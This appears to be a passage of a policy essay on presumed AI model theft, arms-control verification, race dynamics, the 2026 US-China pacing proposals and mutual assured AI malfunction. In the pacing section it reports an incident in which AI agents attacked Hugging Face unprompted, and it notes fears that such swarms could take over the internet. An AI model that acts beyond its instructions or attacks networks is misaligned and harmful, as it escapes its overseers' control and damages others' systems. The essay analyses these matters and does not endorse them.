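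Nuclear powers can reassure each other by letting rivals count their missiles. A participant on the other side of the debate pointed out that counting missiles doesn't give the rival any, whereas copying a model to see how good it is gives the rival the model. A model that can automate research also helps a great deal in building the next model, while a missile does little to help a country build another. The first participant accepted that this was an important argument against letting such models spread, but thought that computing power might matter more than the weights, which would make models more like missiles.

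If developers use theft to verify what their rivals have, they make the presumption of theft true. Another suggestion was to let rivals send questions to a model without copying it. They could still distil some of its abilities, and they could not be sure that the owner was showing its best model or had not deliberately weakened it. A developer that fears being behind wants to know that the owner has nothing better, but a demonstration can only prove that the owner's AI is at least as good as the model shown.

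Access to unreleased models also matters for agreements to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that make such an agreement but can see each other's internal progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more attractive it is to break the agreement. Access to last year's model would therefore do little to hold such an agreement together.

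### What an inspection gives away

Agreed inspections would not have to produce certainty, only enough confidence to take each side past the threshold at which restraint pays in an assurance game. States still rarely accept them. Coe and Vaynman explain this by a trade-off between two requirements for any arms control deal:

1. **Transparency.** Monitoring must be good enough at catching cheats that cheating does not pay.
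2. **Security.** What the monitors learn must not help their own side so much that it would rather attack, or build more arms, than keep the deal.

In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt at secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and so the most it can take away. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of arming.

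If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, monitoring must catch at least 44% of attempts. If a more valuable weapon raises *G* to 90, it must catch at least 78%. If inspectors can catch only 60% of attempts without exposing something dangerous, a deal is possible in the first case but not the second. If there were no danger of exposure, inspectors could go wherever they needed to, so a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

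Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly and make agreement look easier than it would probably be. The first is that everyone learns immediately when cheating succeeds, but a government could finish a powerful AI system and keep it secret. The second is that monitors never raise a false alarm, but a mistaken presumption of theft would be one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it without inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had guaranteed France's security, and inspectors would have shown the French that it could do little to honor the guarantee.

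Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces even though he had no forbidden weapons, because inspectors would have learned how his guards protected him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with people plotting against him. Senior American officials thought he must be hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not exposed his security, they would have reassured the United States and prevented the 2003 war. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motives, but their conclusion about the war is less certain, since Washington was also trying to overthrow him.

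The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept these themselves. They later proposed to inspect only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. This would miss some violations, but it would catch enough of them and reveal much less.

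### Weights, chips and data centres

The trade-off is especially severe for model weights. An inspector who can read the file can copy it, so complete transparency would have the same effect as theft. Inspectors also could not prove that a government had no stolen copy, because several terabytes of weights fit on a few hard drives, which could be in any office in the country.

Chips are easier to monitor because training a leading model takes so many of them. A device like the missile sensor might report how much computing power a training run had used without revealing anything about the model. It could show whether the rival was building much on top of what it might have stolen, though not whether a theft had occurred. If inspectors could account for most of a country's chips, they could also estimate how good a hidden model might be, but only roughly, because better algorithms get more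 out of the same chips.

Data centres, like battleships, are large and slow to build, and satellites can find them without anyone's permission. Inspectors sent inside to calm fears of theft would learn the layout, the guards' routines and the network connections, which could help their government steal the weights or sabotage the site. A laboratory with poor security would have the most to lose from such a visit, much as Britain did with its empty stores.

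Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for a closed government than for a country where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites. By that reasoning, China would find inspections harder to accept than the United States would. American companies would still object to Chinese inspectors, for commercial as well as military reasons.

Researchers disagree about whether agreed monitoring could work for AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. Verification has worked in the past under those conditions.

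Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that monitors would have to inspect both economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

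Vaynman and Volpe seem more accurate about AI today, since the companies that build the most capable models sell them to ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman's description would better fit a secret government project, but such a project could start with a commercial model and might be nearly finished by the time it looked different from civilian AI.

### How satellites ended the missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a well-documented case of a government wrongly believing its rival was ahead and then learning the truth. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

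A 1968 paper by the intelligence official Howard Stoertz, in a CIA file (1970), traces how American estimates changed. The last figure in the table comes from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

| When the estimate dates from | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
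| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| Later figure for 1961 | 4 |

The United States had 40 ICBMs in 1961, so there was a gap of ten to one, in its own favour.

American analysts knew a good deal about how Soviet missiles performed, because they could monitor the test flights, but very little about how many the Soviets had deployed. According to the CIA paper, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment, which was sound because they could not watch most of the country. But they then estimated deployment from what the Soviets were able to build and had good reason to want. The Soviets had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones. People who presume a theft because a rival has the skill and motive to commit it reason in the same way.

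Contrary evidence did not change the estimate immediately. In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers reported that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, but the official range had barely changed by the presidential election that November. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives the same range and records that every member of the intelligence board thought more than 200 missiles unlikely. The members disagreed about where in the range the number would fall, but the whole range was far too high.

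Satellites did much to correct the US overestimate of Soviet missiles. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, and that a mission in late 1961 proved that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of missiles. A CIA history (1975) also credits spies and intercepted communications.

The American buildup continued after the photographs ended the belief in a Soviet lead, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Officials could point to the better Soviet missiles that began to appear in 1962, and by then the government had already committed to a large programme. It might have built even more if it had still believed in the gap. Judging by these numbers, though, accurate information is much better at correcting a belief than at stopping a programme that the belief helped to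 start.

Satellites could settle the argument in 1961 because the alleged missiles would have needed large, visible launch sites. They could also test a claim that China had a huge hidden data centre, but not a claim that it had a stolen model file.

### When knowing makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information can increase the risk of disaster. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety. A team gets 1 point if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, where *e* is the enmity between them, and 0 if there is a disaster.

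They compared three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

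Ignorance is safest because no team knows that it is weak and needs to gamble. When each team knows only its own capability (private information), the weak teams cut safety most, and this is dangerous mainly when all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities (full information), a strong team also cuts safety if a rival is close behind. Full information is therefore usually the most dangerous case, but it is safer than private information when enmity is low and the range of capabilities is small (third row).

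The most capable team always wins in this model, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a contest between two states, using a parameter *m* to measure how reliably better performance wins. With *m* at 6, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety against an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. In their main example, full information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting safety improves a state's chance of winning too little, and the benefit of discovering that the rival is far away outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

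Their historical examples fit both effects. They attribute the American missile buildup to private information, because the United States wrongly thought it was far behind. Sputnik illustrates the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme, but he changed his mind when the launch showed everyone how far the Soviets had got, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples show that both effects are possible but not which is more common. Fernández Domingos and Han found matching of unsafe choices, which also suggests that haste can spread when rivals can see it.

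Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be high when a new technology is a version of an existing one, because developers then have a good idea of what more effort will achieve. This fits building a larger version of today's AI models better than searching for an unknown breakthrough. Full information could therefore be dangerous between AI developers that are closely matched and bitterly opposed.

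A developer that presumes theft is in a different position, because it already believes that its rival is close. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows everything, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a team with a lead of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly presumed that a theft had wiped out its lead, it would choose 0. The model does not include mistaken beliefs, but its rule suggests that learning the truth would halve this team's risk of disaster if it won.

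Accurate information can hardly further alarm a developer that presumes its models have been stolen, so the case for giving it more is stronger than the general results suggest. But a rival that thought it was hopelessly behind might start cutting back on safety if it learned that it was close. The developer can avoid this by improving its own intelligence and detection, which give the rival no information, before it agrees to mutual inspection.

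### Whether faster development would bring clarity

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could shorten this period and so make war by miscalculation less likely. AGI could then help governments simulate crises and see how others might interpret their actions.

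Her argument assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She suggests that they could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor the energy use of large training runs. These measures would reduce uncertainty however fast AI develops. Faster development would reduce it only if AGI brought clarity when it arrived, and her own historical example suggests that it might not. The period she describes as one of deep uncertainty and repeated crises, from 1945 to 1962, came after the atomic bomb arrived.

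Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He reports that AI companies now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held one back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. But shorter testing leaves less time to learn what a model can do, so a faster race could leave developers more uncertain about their own models as well as their rivals'.

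## Breaking the loop with restraint, reassurance and deterrence

A developer can know how good a rival's models are without knowing what the rival plans to do with them. A government can give up some advantage to show it is peaceful, but an aggressive government might do the same if it expected to gain more from being trusted than it gave up.

### What makes restraint convincing

Andrew Kydd, whose model explains how suspicion can grow between peaceful states, also worked out how they might reduce it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argued that a peaceful state can earn trust with a costly signal, a concession that it can accept but an aggressive state would refuse.

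Suppose a state gains 6 points from being trusted, whether it is peaceful or aggressive. By slowing its AI development, a peaceful state loses 4 points and an aggressive one loses 9, because the aggressive state planned to use the lead it would give up. Only a peaceful state gains overall by slowing down, so a rival can believe that a state that does so is peaceful. If the slowdown were a third as long, the losses would be 1.3 and 3 points. Both kinds of state would then be willing to slow down to earn trust, so the rival would learn nothing from it. If the slowdown were twice as long, even a peaceful state would lose 8 points, so neither kind would do it.

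Most signals only shift the odds that a rival is aggressive. The developer in the earlier example thinks there is a 30% chance of this. If 60% of fearful rivals would slow down but only 20% of aggressive ones would, seeing the rival slow down lowers the developer's estimate to 12.5%, and seeing it carry on raises the estimate to 46%.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more gradual approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has agreed to anything, and invites a reply. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but only enough to restore the balance. Osgood wanted each side to keep its nuclear weapons throughout, so that no single step could be fatal.

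Small steps are safe but easy to fake. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. Kennedy's pledge probably helped, but the Cuban missile crisis had already given both sides a reason to compromise. He also gave up little by making the pledge, since the United States had finished a large series of tests the previous autumn.

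When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in 1985, American officials dismissed the move as propaganda. In 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. That was much harder to dismiss, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted those divisions.

### What a developer could offer a suspected thief

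A developer that presumes theft has to consider what a concession would cost if its rival really has the model:

| Signal | Cost if the rival has the model | Whether an aggressive sender might fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the model's test results | Almost none, because the rival can test its own copy | Yes, because it is so cheap |
| Keeping a finished model off the market | Lost sales, while the rival goes on using its copy | Yes, because it could still use the model in private |
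| Pausing the next training run | Some of the lead, depending on the rival's chips | Less likely, if others can check the pause |
| Calling off one's own spies | A chance to find out whether the theft happened | Yes, because the rival can't see whether they have gone |
| Letting the rival buy more chips | The main thing the thief still lacks | Unlikely |

The signal in the last row is both the most convincing and the most dangerous, and a US government that presumed theft would be least willing to send it.

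A pause might set a developer back less than it seems. Suppose a rival has copied the developer's best model and has a fifth of its computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, as in the earlier example of countries X and Y, a three-month pause lets the rival get ahead by only about 18 days of the developer's work at full speed. The developer would catch up about three weeks after it resumed. If the rival had equal computing power, the developer would stay three months behind. The setback from sending this signal therefore depends heavily on how many chips each side has, which is much easier to estimate than the chance of an undetected theft.

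An innocent rival knows that it has no copy, so it may think the pausing developer is giving up only part of a comfortable lead. It would see the pause as a real risk to the developer only if it knew that the developer believed its model had been stolen. A public accusation could make the pause more convincing by revealing that belief, but the accusation itself would look hostile.

Governments can also take risks that companies can't, because a nuclear power keeps the reserve that Osgood wanted. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the strike would be too complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, the United States could make a mistaken AI concession and lose a great deal of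 money and influence without becoming defenceless.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Simon Willison's weblog). The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026).

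The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' problem in the same way. But if the problem really is a prisoner's dilemma, the tools would have to include penalties as well as checks on competitors.

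The letter was a weak signal to Beijing because employees cannot commit their companies, let alone their government. Its value lies in the tools, which could make later signals harder to fake. The letter offers little protection against espionage. The text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists developing security measures among the uses of extra time, but the request concerns only the pace of automated AI development.

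In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that summer without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

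His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
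3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said research itself was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would do little to reassure a foreign government, which worries about what a laboratory can do as well as what it sells. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

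Embedded evaluators would mainly reassure other American companies. If a laboratory promised to spend an extra month on testing, an evaluator could tell its competitors whether it had done so. But an evaluator working for an American organisation could hardly reassure Beijing about how the American government would use the resulting model. Embedding evaluators could also make spying easier, because each one is another person who could leak secrets or lose a password.

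Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier to accept in Washington but less convincing in Beijing, because even an aggressive United States would accept a slowdown that preserved its lead. Alberto quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper would probably have criticised almost any American plan, but this one was easy to argue against.

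Americans have raised a similar doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader, but the leader also has the most to lose if it slows down alone. Amodei's plan largely avoids that risk, because Anthropic acted alone only on evaluators and left the slowdown to be coordinated with others.

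Amodei's plan does deal with espionage. He wanted any slowdown to come with limits on chip exports to China, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would make stealing harder, but they don't involve either government agreeing to spy less.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the most advanced models. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. A law would be a stronger signal than a promise, because a company could not drop it whenever a competitor caught up. But Amodei still thought a pause was neither feasible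 nor desirable, and he insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that he wanted to race more carefully while keeping China behind.

### The dialogue and incident channel

The September agreement between Trump and Xi dealt with communication and did not address the pace of AI development. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as later saying that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release.

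The channel could be useful if an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A quick warning and an offer to help stop the agents could provide some of that assurance, and would be more convincing than an apology after the victim had traced the attack.

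A stolen model is a harder problem. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement's text even defines an incident, and gave a stolen model as one possible case. If it does, an American official could use the channel to ask whether China has taken a company's weights. But China would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so the denial would not be useful evidence. The call might still help if the official described a suspicious transfer and China produced records showing where the data went, but a developer that only presumes theft has no transfer to describe.

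The two governments were slow to put the channel into practice. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say in his remarks of 10 November whether it was working. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though this short item from a news aggregator is weak evidence of what the phrase covers. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent described the leaders' understanding about military AI on television, saying that both wanted people involved in any military decision an AI system makes.

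Each of the 2026 proposals bears mainly on one link of the loop:

| Proposal | Link it could weaken | What it would do about espionage |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | From presumed theft to racing, once the tools exist | Give developers time to improve security |
| Amodei's plan | From presumed theft to racing, mainly among American companies | Make theft and distillation harder |
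| Dialogue and incident channel | From espionage to suspicion | Perhaps allow questions about a stolen model |

None of them would limit spying itself, as the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi did for trade secrets.

### The case for firmness

Suppose the Chinese government wants to overtake the United States and already has American models. Every month that American companies pause gives Chinese laboratories another month to build on those models, and China has no reason to pause in return. It may also steal again if it concludes that theft gets it both a model and an American slowdown. This would worry people who have spent years watching China acquire Western technology, whether or not they think in terms of a security dilemma.

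A large lead also has advantages that restraint can't replace. The leader can stop to fix a dangerous fault without falling behind, survive some mistakes about its rival's intentions and offer concessions from a strong position. If restraint fails, the leader may not be able to make up the lost time. On this view, the United States should protect its models, keep chips scarce in China, extend its lead and leave it to China to show that it can be trusted.

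President Trump takes much the same position. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, perhaps two. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he also refused to share more with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him that winning is what counts. Trump's refusal to slow down concerns the development of new models, though Washington does sometimes slow their release. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

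Trump's argument does not rest on presumed theft, since someone who believed that China had America's best models could hardly claim a lead of a year or more. His estimate is well above the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for the gap in test scores. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that confidence in a lead gave Trump more leeway to approve the AI talks, according to The Straits Times. If Chan is right, persuading Trump that China had stolen the models could make him less willing to talk, whether or not it sped up American companies.

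The case for firmness is strongest when a measure works against either kind of rival, as better security does. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts ways of preventing attacks on AGI projects into denial, punishment and positive inducements. If these categories are applied to theft, security is a form of denial, sanctions are a punishment, and a promise to share some benefits of AI is an inducement.

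Mueller warns that punishment depends on knowing who carried out a covert attack, and presumed theft makes this problem worse, because a threat can deter a government only if it expects better treatment when it behaves well. Suppose China loses 20 points whenever it is sanctioned. If the United States imposes sanctions in 60% of the cases where China steals a model and 10% of the cases where it doesn't, China loses an average of 10 more points by stealing. If American officials presume theft and impose sanctions every time, China loses 20 points whether it steals or not, so the sanctions give it no reason not to steal.

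The drawback of getting further ahead is that it could provoke rivals. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Katzke and Futerman consider the extreme case of a superintelligence that could defeat any army. They argue that a state racing to build one risks a major war unless its rivals don't understand the stakes, can't see the project or think they can still win.

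The last exception makes a large lead dangerous, since a rival that is far behind may decide to attack the project while it still can. A rival that had secretly copied the leader's model might feel less pressure to attack, because it would think it still had a chance. All this assumes that AI will bring a decisive military advantage. If it won't, as Fearon argues, a larger lead is less dangerous and less valuable.

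### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using that threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

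A state would have reason to interfere with a rival's superintelligence project whether or not it thought the rival could control the system. A rival that kept control might use the system to dominate everyone else, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a series of escalating responses. A state could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally bomb them. They thought the great powers were already in this situation, and that governments should make it safer by explaining what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

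If MAIM worked, it would weaken the link between presumed theft and racing, because nobody could expect to win a race for dominance. But it would also require a lot of spying. A government would have to know when a rival was bidding for dominance and, if it wanted to corrupt the training run, would need access to the laboratory's network before the run began.

The access a government needs to sabotage a rival's AI project would often allow theft too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted companies to keep their weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A company would therefore need defences that kept them out but still let rival governments sabotage its work. A government could instead threaten to bomb the data centre, which requires no network access, but it would still need inside information to know when to strike.

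Mistakes could do great harm. Suppose a government would lose 100 points if its rival achieved dominance and 20 points by attacking, and that an attack would always work. It should attack if it thinks the chance of a bid for dominance is above 20%. It starts with an estimate of 5% for the coming year. Its spies would see suspicious signs in 80% of years with a real bid and 20% of years without one. If they report such signs, the estimate rises to about 17%, and the government holds back.

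Now suppose the government wrongly presumes that its rival has stolen an advanced model, and so raises its starting estimate to 15%. The same ambiguous report then raises the estimate to 41%, which is enough for the government to attack, even though the attack is more likely than not to be a mistake.

Better spying would not necessarily prevent this. If the government went back to its starting estimate of 5% but cut its false alarms from 20% to 10%, suspicious signs would raise the estimate to 30%. The government would then attack, and in 70% of such cases there would have been no bid for dominance.

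In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected to MAIM mainly because governments would struggle to see a rival's progress. He argued that they would have to rely on indirect signs such as chips and data centres, which might not reveal an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised many Americans that January. Arnold also argued that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that the extra spying MAIM encourages could itself cause a conflict.

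Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). One possible answer to Arnold is that a government doesn't need to see every advance its rivals make. If building superintelligence takes a huge amount of computing power over a long period, the government only has to notice that, and a company with thousands of employees will struggle to hide it. This answer is reasonable for a project that grows steadily out of today's largest data centres, but much weaker for a sudden improvement in algorithms, which a stolen model able to do AI research might bring.

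Even if governments could see well enough, a developer whose training run failed might presume sabotage without evidence, just as it might presume theft. Large runs can fail because of faulty chips or mistakes in the code, and covert sabotage would be designed to look like one of these faults. The developer would therefore have reason to break into its rival's networks to find out whether it had been sabotaged.

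MAIM could therefore leave the loop about as strong as before. The illustrative link strengths used earlier, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, multiply to 0.36. If the threat of sabotage halved the first link to 0.4, but constant intrusions raised the last from 0.5 to 0.9, the product would be about 0.32. If governments also spied harder, raising the middle link from 0.9 to 1.2, the product would be about 0.43.
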